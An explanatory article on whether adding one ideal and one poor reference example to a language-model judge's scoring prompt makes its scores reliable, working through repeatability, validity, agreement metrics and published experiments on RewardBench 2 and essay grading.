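# Does showing a language model one ideal and one poor example make its scores reliable?

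## How a language model scores an answer, and what "reliable" means

A language model is a program that predicts text, and people now also use language models to grade text. A teacher, grants officer or software team pastes each submission into a prompt, asks for a score out of ten, and ranks the submissions by score. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. Scoring each item by itself is direct scoring, often called "pointwise" scoring in papers. In the main alternative, pairwise judging, the judge compares two items and picks the better one.

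Many people add two reference examples to the scoring prompt, one ideal and one poor, hoping to establish what a 10 and a 2 look like. It is hard to tell whether this makes the scores reliable, partly because few experiments use exactly this prompt, and partly because "reliable" covers several properties, and a model can have some without the others.

### From a prompt to a number

Here is a complete two-example prompt, invented for illustration.

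```
Task: Score the answer below for accuracy and completeness.
Scale: whole numbers from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

Question: Why does the Moon go through phases?

Ideal answer (score 10): The Sun always lights half of the Moon. As the Moon orbits the Earth each month, how much of that half we see changes, from none at new moon to all at full moon.

Poor answer (score 2): The Earth's shadow falls on the Moon and
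covers more or less of it on different nights.

Answer to score: The Moon orbits the Earth, so on different nights
we see more or less of its bright side.

Reply with the score only.
```

The model reads the prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or short pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it assigns 55% to "7", 35% to "8" and 10% to "6". The software then picks one token at random with those probabilities, so a hundred runs would give about 55 sevens, 35 eights and 10 sixes. A user who runs the prompt once sees only one of these scores.

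A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the "7" in this example rises to about 70% and the "6" falls to 2%, and as T approaches zero the model should pick the "7" every time. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) found that scores still varied at temperature 0, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic.

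The "10" and the "2" given to the examples are text in the prompt, and they affect the model's score only by changing the probabilities of the text that follows. They may well lead the model to place the item on a scale between the two examples, as the user hopes, but nothing in the process guarantees this, so it needs to be measured.

Real score probabilities can be far more lopsided than the invented ones. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rate journal articles from one to four stars and recorded the probabilities behind its replies. For one article, the model assigned a probability of 99.7% to 3, 0.3% to 2 and 0.005% to 4. Weighting each score by its probability gives 2.997, a finer-grained score than the 3 in the reply. The probabilities also vary between runs. When Thelwall and Yang sent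 one other query five times, the probability of a 3 ranged from 82% to 92%.

Such a distribution can be reduced to one score by taking the most likely score or the average weighted by probability. If a second answer has 55% on "7", 35% on "6" and 10% on "8", its most likely score is 7, the same as the first answer's, but its weighted average is 6.75, compared with 7.25 for the first. Using only the most likely score loses this information, and *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies that loss as a main source of inconsistency between scores and direct comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods in 120 combinations of model, prompt and test set, and the average picked the better text more accurately in 92 of them. Calculating the average requires token probabilities, which are not always available. In 2025, OpenAI's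 interface returned them for only the five most likely tokens, and Google's Gemini returned none.

Asking for an explanation before the score also changes the distribution. On a nine-point scale, Wang and colleagues found that the typical spread of GPT-4o's score probabilities shrank from about 0.8 of a point to 0.3 when the model first wrote a short rationale. The score mostly follows from whichever line of reasoning the model has just written. A narrow distribution after an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the score is right, or even that a fresh explanation would lead to the same score.

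### References that answer the same question, and references that do not

Both reference examples in the Moon prompt answer the same question as the item being scored. The judge can use such a same-question reference as an answer key and check the item against it fact by fact. An other-question reference answers a different question, so it can only show the general standard of work. Someone ranking grant proposals usually has to use other-question references, because each proposal addresses its own problem.

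Experiments differ in whether the examples answer the question being scored, and results from one kind may not carry over to the other. Lail and Markham tested several prompts, including one with a high-scoring and a low-scoring example. That version closely resembles the two-example prompt, but its examples answer other questions from the same broad category, such as mathematics or safety. The examples' scores also came from an earlier run of a model, so they may not be 10 and 2. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) used one scored reference answer to the same question, on a five-point scale, along with a written description of every score level.

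### Three properties that share one name

Repeatability is how consistently a judge gives the same item the same score when the identical prompt is run again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, call this self-reliability. Robustness to references is how little scores and rankings change when someone replaces, reorders or relabels the reference examples. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses "reliable" in a similar sense, to mean consistency across variations of the prompt, and treats this consistency as a condition to check before comparing a judge with people. Validity is how closely the scores agree with a trusted standard, usually human ratings or known correct answers.

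Measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how to turn concepts into numbers, makes a similar distinction. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error, which differs from one application to the next, reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity. They also warn that human ratings of text often rest on vague instructions and shifting definitions, so a judge can agree with those ratings and still fail to measure the quality that matters.

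An invented table of five items shows how a judge can have one of these properties without another. The steady judge and the length judge each give the same scores on every run. The table includes the steady judge with three different pairs of reference examples.

| Item | Human score | Steady judge, pair 1 | Steady judge, pair 2 | Steady judge, pair 3 | Length judge, any pair | Noisy judge, run 1 | Noisy judge, run 2 |
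|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The length judge gives longer answers higher scores. Its scores stay the same when it is run again or given different reference examples, but they have almost nothing to do with merit. The noisy judge gives every item a different score on each of its two runs, though the average of the two matches the human score. The steady judge repeats its scores exactly when the reference examples stay the same, and with pair 1 it ranks the items in the same order as the human scores, but its scores change when the reference examples do.

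Real judges can behave like the length judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges with edits that changed the quality being judged and edits that did not. Judges that scored 0.945 for holding steady under the harmless edits scored only 0.319 for responding to the edits that mattered. So showing that a judge is stable is no substitute for comparing it with a trusted standard.

How much a change of references matters depends on what the user does with the scores. With pair 2, the steady judge scores every item exactly one point higher than with pair 1. The ranking stays the same, so a user who wants only the best two items still gets A and B. But if the pass mark is 7, C fails with pair 1 and passes with pair 2. With pair 3, the judge gives only two different scores instead of five. A ties with B, the other three items tie with one another, and all five pass. Subtracting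 one point would undo the effect of pair 2, but no change to the pass mark can separate C from E with pair 3.

A shift of this kind is easy to miss because a judge's scores can still correlate highly with the true ones. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, mark constructed science answers against ten-element checklists, with the correct verdicts known in advance and no reference examples in the prompt. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge's totals correlated with the true totals at 0.92. But the judge was lenient by about half a checklist element on average, and at pass marks from four to seven elements it got between 4% and 10% of the pass-or-fail decisions wrong. Compression also matters in practice, because scores from real judges often bunch near the top of the scale, as Girrbach, Su and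 colleagues (2025) found in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*.

### The measures, worked on the same five items

Rank correlation compares two orderings and ignores the size of the scores. The usual version, Spearman's, runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The human order is A, B, C, D, E and the length judge's order is B, D, E, A, C. The rank differences are 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2, their squares add up to 22, and the correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. When items tie, each gets the average of the ranks they cover, and Spearman's is calculated as an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Some studies instead report Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that the two lists put in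 the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. The length judge puts five pairs in the same order as the humans and five in the opposite order, so its tau is zero.

Quadratic weighted kappa, which is common in essay grading, does take the size of the scores into account. It equals one minus a ratio, whose numerator is the average squared gap between the two scores for each item and whose denominator is the average squared gap expected if the same scores were paired at random. For the steady judge with pair 1, the gaps from the human scores are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the average squared gap is 0.6. Pairing every human score with every judge score gives an average of 8.84. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6/8.84 = 0.93. Because the gaps are squared, one error of four points counts as much as sixteen errors of one point.

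Flip rate and mean absolute deviation measure how much scores change when the prompt changes, and neither requires human scores. Li and colleagues define flip rate as the share of items whose score differs from the baseline, and mean absolute deviation as the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. Moving the steady judge from pair 1 to pair 3 changes the five scores by 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the flip rate is 80% and the mean absolute deviation is 1.6 points.

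| Scores | Spearman correlation with human scores | Quadratic weighted kappa with human scores | Flip rate after leaving pair 1 | Mean absolute deviation after leaving pair 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady judge, pair 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Steady judge, pair 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Steady judge, pair 3 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Length judge | −0.10 | −0.13 | 0% | 0.0 |

The length judge has the best figures for stability and the worst for validity. Pair 2 doesn't harm the ranking but has a higher flip rate than pair 3. The compressed scores from pair 3 keep a fairly high rank correlation, but their kappa falls sharply. If a paper reports only one of these columns, the same reference examples can look harmless or very harmful, depending on the column.

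Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, or among repeated runs of one judge. It also equals one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The noisy judge's two runs differ by two points on every item, so the average squared difference is 4. Two scores drawn at random from all ten would have an average squared difference of 15.2, so alpha is 1 − 4/15.2 = 0.74, slightly below 0.8, the conventional threshold for good agreement. Alpha also depends on how the researcher counts disagreement. If every difference counts as complete disagreement, however small, the same two runs give an alpha of −0.07.

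The correction for chance matters most when one score dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Raw agreement between runs can likewise overstate the reliability of judges whose scores bunch together.

Alpha and kappa also depend on which items are scored. Suppose the noisy judge scored five items of equal merit, giving each a 5 on one run and a 7 on the other, in varying order. Each item's scores would still differ by two points between runs, but alpha would drop from 0.74 to −0.8, because it compares that inconsistency with the differences between items, and these items have no real differences. Zhu showed the effect in a simulation, using a related coefficient that measures how consistently the elements of a checklist rank the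 answers. Changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved that coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%. A low figure for a set of uniformly good essays may therefore be weak evidence about the judge.

### What models copied from their examples in 2021

Concerns about reference examples date back to experiments on classification, before language models were commonly used as judges. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label a new one. They found that GPT-3 favoured the label that was most common among the examples (majority-label bias) and the label shown last (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative, a smaller version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new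 reviews negative. Reordering the examples could raise that model's accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

One of their tests closely resembles a two-example prompt. They showed GPT-3 a negative review, then a positive one, and then "N/A" in place of a review to classify. A neutral classifier would split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 put 61.8% on "Positive". This fits recency bias, since the positive example came last, but one prompt isn't enough to distinguish that from a general preference for the word "Positive".

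Zhao and colleagues found that the damage was mostly a shift, like the one pair 2 causes in the table. In one of their examples, the model gave too much probability to "Positive" across the reviews but still put them mostly in the right order, so moving the cut-off from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, give reason to doubt that correcting a shift is enough. They tested all 24 orders of four examples on models of very different sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy on film reviews and others around 50%. A correction of the kind Zhao and colleagues proposed raised accuracy but left a wide gap between good and bad orders. Good orders for one model also did not carry over to another. One order that reached 88.7% on a version of GPT-2 fell to 51.6% on the next size down. *Order Matters* (2025)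 separates the effect of the choice of examples from that of their order, and also reports that universally good orders are hard to identify.

Larger models were more consistent on some tasks. Lu and colleagues measured 93.9% accuracy on film reviews for the largest GPT-3, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across prompts. The same model's standard deviation was 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

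These numbers may not apply directly to a present-day judge, because GPT-3 is several generations old and choosing between two labels is a different job from choosing among ten scores. A prompt with one good answer and one bad one has no majority label, but it does have a last label. If recency bias carries over, putting the ideal example last should raise scores and putting the poor one last should lower them. Later sections cover tests of whether judges show these biases, starting with direct trials of good and bad examples. They then turn to work such as *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, in which Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) varied the balance of labels shown to a judge that answers only yes or no.

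## A direct test of a good example, a bad example, and both

Lail and Markham's experiment is the closest published test of the two-example prompt. They gave a judge a good example, a bad example, both or neither, and counted how often it gave the right answer the highest score. The examples made little measurable difference. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised accuracy by almost ten points, and adding one sentence on what to look for raised it by two or three. The detailed figures are in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026), a version of the study under Lail's name alone.

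### The questions, the answers and the prompt

The questions come from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which gives each question one right answer and three wrong ones. For factual questions, the team collected mistakes that models made unprompted and also told models to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 picked the most accurate of each four. The team then discarded the questions on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. They checked every maths item by hand. Other categories test whether an answer stays on topic, obeys a precise instruction (such as avoiding the letter "u") or handles a harmful request properly. Lail left out a category in which several answers are right, and kept 1,753 questions.

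The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It received one answer at a time, wrote a short explanation and then gave a whole-number score from 1 to 10, so this was direct scoring. Lail counted a question as correct only if the right answer scored strictly higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counted as an error.

All the versions with examples used other-question references. Lail drew another question at random from the same category and put it in the prompt with one of its answers and a score out of ten. The good example was a right answer and the bad example was a wrong one. One more version took its example from a different category, to check whether the subject mattered.

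GPT-5.4 had scored the examples itself in an earlier call, which is the biggest departure from the prompt people usually write. If it had given a plausible wrong answer an 8, the prompt would have shown that answer as the bad example with a score of 8. The two examples' scores may therefore have been much closer together than a 10 and a 2.

### What the examples changed

| Reference example in the prompt | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy, average of eight calls | Cost of one call, relative to no example |
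|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.0 |
| Good | 72.4% | 81.0% | 1.4 |
| Bad | 73.8% | 81.7% | 1.5 |
| Good and bad | 72.8% | 81.5% | 1.9 |
| From a different category | 72.4% | 81.7% | 1.5 |

The two examples together raised accuracy by 1.1 points and nearly doubled the cost with one call per answer. They did not change accuracy with eight calls per answer.

Lail gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±2.1 points for the one-call figures and ±1.8 points for the averaged ones. A difference between two such figures is less certain than either figure alone. The judge scored the same questions with and without examples, so the two sets of results aren't independent. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about −1.9 to +4.1 around that 1.1-point gain. A question-by-question comparison could narrow the interval, but it might not narrow it by much. If adding an example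 changed the outcome on 20% of the questions, the interval would still be about ±2 points.

That is roughly as large as the biggest gain in the table, the 2.1 points from the bad example. Lail suggests that a judge may find it easier to distinguish an answer from a known failure. That may be true, but the best of four noisy results tends to look better than it is, and after averaging, the bad example's advantage over no example was only 0.2 points. The example from a different category did as well as the good example on one call and slightly better on eight, so there is no sign that the judge learned anything about the subject.

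Lail describes these results as slightly more uniform than the table shows. Lail reports one-call gains of one to two points, but two of the four are 0.7. Lail also says every averaged result is within 0.2 points of the 81.5% baseline, but the one for the good example is 0.5 points below it. Both discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty.

No single category shows a clear benefit either. Maths accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.6% with both examples, but there were only 183 maths questions, and the interval is about seven points either side. Accuracy on precise instructions fell from 34.0% to 31.9%, which is also well within the range of chance variation. Overall, the test makes a large average benefit from this kind of example unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

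### Why averaging helped more

A judge that gives whole-number scores produces many ties, and averaging repeated scores breaks many of them. Suppose a judge gives a right answer a 9 on 45% of calls and a wrong answer a 9 on 25% of calls, and otherwise gives each an 8. If it scores each answer once, the two tie just over half the time, the right one wins 34% of the time and the wrong one wins 14%. If it scores each answer eight times and the user compares the averages, ties fall to about 14% and the right answer wins 73% of the time. Averaging recovers a preference already present in the judge's score probabilities, without making the judge better at telling the answers apart on a single call.

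GPT-5.4's results follow a similar pattern. Ties fell from 353 questions (20.4%) with one call to 77 (4.5%) with eight. Assuming these were all ties for first place, the kind that lower accuracy, they accounted for 20.4 of the 28.3 percentage points of error with one call. Averaging resolved ties on about 16% of the questions, while accuracy rose by 9.8 points. The remaining six points became outright mistakes, with a wrong answer alone in first place, which rose from 7.9% of questions to 14.0%.

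So the gain depends heavily on how one counts ties. When Malik and colleagues score judges on the same questions, they give the right answer half a point in a two-way tie, a third in a three-way tie and a quarter in a four-way tie. If all of Lail's ties were two-way ties that included the right answer, this rule would raise the one-call figure to 81.9% and the averaged figure to 83.7%. The gain from averaging would shrink from 9.8 points to 1.8. The real gain is probably larger than 1.8 points, since some ties will involve more answers or leave out the right one. Still, a user who would otherwise break ties at random can expect a gain of less than 9.8 points.

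Ties may also explain why the examples' small gains disappeared with averaging. If an example led the judge to spread its scores out a little, it would break some ties and raise one-call accuracy, but averaging breaks the same ties without an example. Lail gives a similar explanation, that averaging has already removed most of the noise that an example might have reduced.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few calls.

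| Judge | One call | Two calls | Three calls | Five calls | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

For the full model, more than half of the total gain comes from the second call. Two whole-number scores can average to a half-point, which separates many answers that would otherwise tie. The smaller models gain more. Eight calls to GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one call to the full model and are 7.5 points more accurate, at least when ties count as errors.

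Averaging raised accuracy even at temperature 0, from 72.5% with one call to 77.1% with eight, because scores still vary at that setting. At temperature 1 the gain was about twice as large, and one-call accuracy was much the same at every temperature tested. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, which is Lail's explanation for the variation at temperature 0, seems to be only part of the cause. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation to changes in server load, which users can't control. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the calculation for each request.

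Averaging can't remove an error that the judge makes on every call. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but no more accurate. This is compatible with Lail's result because the two tests use the scores differently. If a judge marks every essay 10% too low, its average over eight calls will also be 10% too low, and comparing its marks with human marks will show the full error. In Lail's test, the same judge scores all four answers, so marking them all too low by the same proportion doesn't affect which one comes first.

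### One sentence of criteria

The standard RewardBench 2 prompt tells the judge to consider general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Lail added one sentence, worded differently for each category. The maths version told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. When the prompt contained no examples, the added sentence raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% with one call, and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight. Maths improved most, from 61.2% to 73.2% with one call. The sentence increased the cost by about 10%, compared with 90% for the two examples.

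Combining the sentence with a bad example was no better than using the sentence alone. Accuracy with eight calls fell from 83.6% to 82.6% for the full model and from 81.5% to 79.2% for GPT-5.4 mini. Neither drop is large enough to show that the bad example did harm, but there is no sign that adding it to the sentence helped.

Lail fixed the wording before running the experiments, so the sentences couldn't have been picked for their scores. But each sentence named the kind of defect that made answers in its category wrong, which many users won't be able to do. On factual questions, for instance, the sentence warned against false claims, which distinguished the wrong answers from the right ones. A grants officer may recognise a strong proposal without being able to say what makes it strong. That person can't write an equally specific sentence, and is also the person most likely to use examples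 instead.

Lail also has a commercial interest in the result. Lail works for Composo, which provides software for evaluating language-model applications, and in the software's sample code the user supplies a one-sentence criterion. The product therefore already uses the technique that performed best. However, Lail has published the code and raw data, and collecting the data cost only about $1,500, so a sceptic could repeat the experiment.

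### What one fixed pair could still do

In the five-item example above, pair 2 raised all of the steady judge's scores by one point, which changed which items passed but not their ranking. Lail's accuracy figure could not detect such a shift. All four answers to a question share the same examples, so their scores would rise together, and the same answer would still come first unless scores hit the top of the scale. A test that measures only which answer comes first can't show whether examples make a pass mark more or less trustworthy.

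The second gap, which matters more to someone who only wants a ranking, is that the test doesn't show how much accuracy depends on the choice of examples. People who write a two-example prompt normally choose one pair and keep it for the whole batch. Lail drew new examples for every question, so the 72.8% for both examples is an average over some 1,700 random draws. If half of all possible pairs raised accuracy to 78% and the other half lowered it to 68%, the average would be 73%, and the examples would look harmless even though a user's accuracy would depend on which pair they picked. To measure robustness to references, an experimenter would have to keep one pair for all the questions, repeat the whole run with other pairs, and report how much the results varied.

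The task was also easier in some respects than ranking real submissions. The judge had to find one right answer among three wrong ones, whereas a teacher with thirty competent essays needs to tell a 7 from an 8. The texts were also short, with a typical scoring call containing about 576 tokens, or a few hundred words, including the question and the answer. Two full essays as references would make the prompt far longer, and Lail notes that nobody knows how well these techniques carry over to long prompts.

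A smaller experiment used examples scored by people, which avoids having the judge label its own references. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had models rate 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence, from 1 to 3 on six qualities such as originality and emotion. They then measured how closely the models' rankings of the texts matched the ranking from five people's average ratings. They tried three sets of examples: the texts people had scored highest, those they had scored lowest, and a mixture of high, medium and low.

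Mixing good and bad examples worked better than using either kind alone, but no better than using no examples. The scores stayed largely the same as without examples, and in several cases agreed less well with the human ratings. These results come from GPT-4.1, which the team chose because it had done best with examples in pilot runs. For the other models in those runs, examples generally reduced agreement with people. The findings may not extend to essays scored out of ten, because the test used a three-point scale, which leaves little room for an example to refine a score. People may also disagree about whether one line of verse is more original than another, and an example can't resolve that disagreement.

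Modarres and colleagues also placed a reference text beside each item and asked the judge which was better. The verdicts depended strongly on the choice of reference, and no single reference helped consistently. This was pairwise judging, so it doesn't show that scores would vary as much. But an average over many random draws would hide this kind of dependence on a particular reference.

### Examples compared with reasoning

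Lail switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it replies, leaving only the short explanation that the prompt requires. Every version used this setting, so it gives none of them an advantage. But the test doesn't show whether examples would help a judge that reasons, or whether the money would be better spent on reasoning.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) addressed the second of these. They tested small Qwen 3 models on the original RewardBench, the predecessor of the set that Lail used. The judge chose the better of two answers, so this test is further from the two-example prompt than Lail's. Each example contained a question, two answers and the correct choice, with no scores out of ten. The researchers ran every comparison with the answers in both orders, so a preference for whichever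 came first could not inflate the results.

The table gives the results for the largest model tested, which has four billion parameters. The average is the plain mean of the four categories.

| Addition to the basic prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Computing, relative to basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
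| Three examples | 92.0% | 65.5% | 90.6% | 80.7% | 82.2% | 3.7 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Reference answer to the same question | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Written rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Repeated verdicts, combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Reasoning mode | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

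Seven examples raised the average by 4.5 points and needed about eight times as much computing, because the model had to process all of them for every comparison. Reasoning raised it by 10.5 points with less than twice the computing. Examples helped this model more than they helped GPT-5.4. This may be because it is a much weaker judge with more room to improve, or because it was given correct verdicts instead of scores it had made up itself. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

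Safety was the exception, where seven examples beat reasoning by four points and a written rubric beat both. Jayarao and colleagues point out that judging a refusal means applying a specific policy, such as declining briefly without repeating the harmful content. More reasoning can't supply someone else's policy, but examples can convey some of it and a clear statement can convey more. The same could be true of a teacher's own rules for an essay, though Jayarao and colleagues didn't test that.

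A single unscored reference answer to the same question, written by Claude Sonnet 3.5, worked better on average than seven examples about other questions. Most of the difference came from the reasoning tasks, where the judge could check each answer against the reference. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was slightly less accurate on average with the reference than without it, presumably because it couldn't follow the reference answer.

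Combining repeated verdicts took three times the computing and added only 0.9 points, whereas three calls added 6.7 points in Lail's result. The models and questions differ, but repetition also had less room to help here. A judge that must choose between two answers produces no tied scores, so repeating the question can only correct verdicts that change from one call to the next.

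## Examples in the grading of essays and journal articles

Lail tested whether a judge could pick out a known right answer. In essay grading, experimenters can instead compare the judge's scores with people's marks, because public collections contain thousands of essays marked by people. They can show the judge a few marked essays and have it score the rest. Examples have often helped more in these experiments than they helped GPT-5.4. But the studies closest to the two-example prompt date from 2024 and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have replaced.

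### One weak essay and one strong one

In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) used two tasks from a public collection of school writing. Eighth graders had argued about the usefulness of computers, and seventh graders had written about patience. Two people had marked every essay, from 1 to 6 for the computer essays and from 0 to 15 for the patience essays. GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2 scored the essays after receiving the marking guide the human raters had used.

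Without examples, ChatGPT marked very harshly. It gave the computer essays an average of 1.9, compared with 4.3 from the human raters, and its scores varied less than theirs. Kundu and Barbosa then tried changes to the prompt on smaller samples. They gave ChatGPT two marked essays, one with a lower score and one with a higher. Llama stopped responding when the prompt grew past about 2,500 tokens, so it got only one marked essay. In a separate test, they added only the students' school year to the prompt. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each judge's scores and one human rater's.

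| Judge | Essay task | Basic prompt | School year added | Examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Computers | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.65 (two examples) |
| ChatGPT | Patience | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.50 (two examples) |
| Llama 2 | Computers | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.69 (one example) |
| Llama 2 | Patience | 0.46 or 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.52 (one example) |

ChatGPT's gains are large and also appear with the other human rater. The samples contained 100 essays on computers and 200 on patience. With 100 essays, the 95% intervals are about 0.18 to 0.52 for the value of 0.36 and 0.52 to 0.75 for the value of 0.65, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

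Llama's results are harder to interpret. Its correlation on the computer essays fell by 0.10 when the prompt included an example, but also by 0.08 when the prompt only mentioned the school year. Llama may have been sensitive to any change in a prompt that already worked well. On the patience essays, the paper gives two figures for the basic prompt that differ by as much as the smaller estimate of the gain from the example.

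Kundu and Barbosa say they chose the two examples carefully to match the human scores. They give no results for other pairs, or for the weak or strong essay alone. A different pair might have produced a smaller gain, and the experiment does not show which of the two essays produced the gain.

The sampling also inflates the models' correlations. Kundu and Barbosa took 20 essays at each score, from 2 to 6 for the computer essays and from 3 to 12 for the patience essays. In the full collection, most computer essays scored around 4. Essays are easier to rank when many are very good or very bad, and Llama's correlation on the computer essays was 0.79 in the balanced sample but 0.59 in the full set. The two human raters' agreement was 0.72 on the full set, so ChatGPT's 0.65 on the balanced sample does not show that it came close to human agreement.

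ChatGPT's improvement may also have come from rewarding longer essays. Human marks in this collection follow length closely. Across all the computer essays, one rater's marks correlated with essay length at 0.74, slightly more than with the other rater's marks. ChatGPT's scores without examples correlated with length at only 0.20. If the strong example was much longer than the weak one, the pair may have led ChatGPT to reward length. Its agreement with the raters would then have risen even if it had become no better at recognising good writing. Kundu and Barbosa did not report how ChatGPT's scores related to length once the prompt contained examples.

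Even so, human-marked examples can show a model how particular markers use their scale, which Lail's examples could not. A marking scale is partly a convention, so an essay alone doesn't show whether these markers would give it a 3 or a 4. ChatGPT's scoring was far from the markers' convention, so it had a lot to gain from seeing essays they had marked. Lail's judge saw only examples it had scored itself, so it could not learn anyone else's convention from them.

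### Why the order of two examples matters

In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) measured how much the choice and order of examples affect a model's scores. The study used 72 essays by learners of English, of which experts had rated a third high, a third medium and a third low. Yoshida tried all 39 possible sequences of one, two or three of these ratings and filled each sequence with three different sets of essays. With one prompt that had no examples, this made 118 prompts. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 scored all 72 essays with every prompt, at temperature 0 and on a five-point scale. In the prompts, high examples had a score of 4, medium examples a 3 and low examples a 2.

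Yoshida compared results across a fixed group of prepared example sets, which comes much closer than Lail's random draws to directly measuring how much results depend on the choice of reference examples.

Yoshida then used regression to separate recency bias from majority-label bias. A regression estimates how much each feature of the prompt moves the score when the other features stay the same. The equation was:

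```
score / 5 = constant
  + a1 × (number of high examples)
  + a2 × (number of medium examples)
  + a3 × (number of low examples)
  + b1 × (1 if the last example is high, otherwise 0)
  + b2 × (1 if the last example is medium, otherwise 0)
  + b3 × (1 if the last example is low, otherwise 0)
```

The a coefficients measure majority-label bias and the b coefficients measure recency bias. Yoshida fitted the equation to each essay separately, using the 81 prompts with three examples, and averaged the coefficients over the 72 essays. The table shows these averages, with the statistically significant ones in bold.

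| Model version | Last is high | Last is medium | Last is low | Number high | Number medium | Number low | Effect of high last instead of low last, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | **0.0123** | 0.0013 | **−0.0136** | −0.0024 | **0.0060** | **−0.0036** | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5, Nov. 2023 | **0.0136** | 0.0037 | **−0.0173** | −0.0005 | 0.0021 | −0.0017 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5, Jan. 2024 | **0.0150** | **0.0057** | **−0.0207** | −0.0049 | −0.0007 | **0.0057** | 0.38 |
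| GPT-4, June 2023 | **0.0020** | 0.0015 | **−0.0035** | 0.0014 | −0.0013 | −0.0001 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, Nov. 2023 | −0.0013 | **0.0023** | −0.0010 | 0.0023 | −0.0024 | 0.0001 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, Jan. 2024 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | −0.0004 | −0.0005 | 0.0009 | −0.03 |

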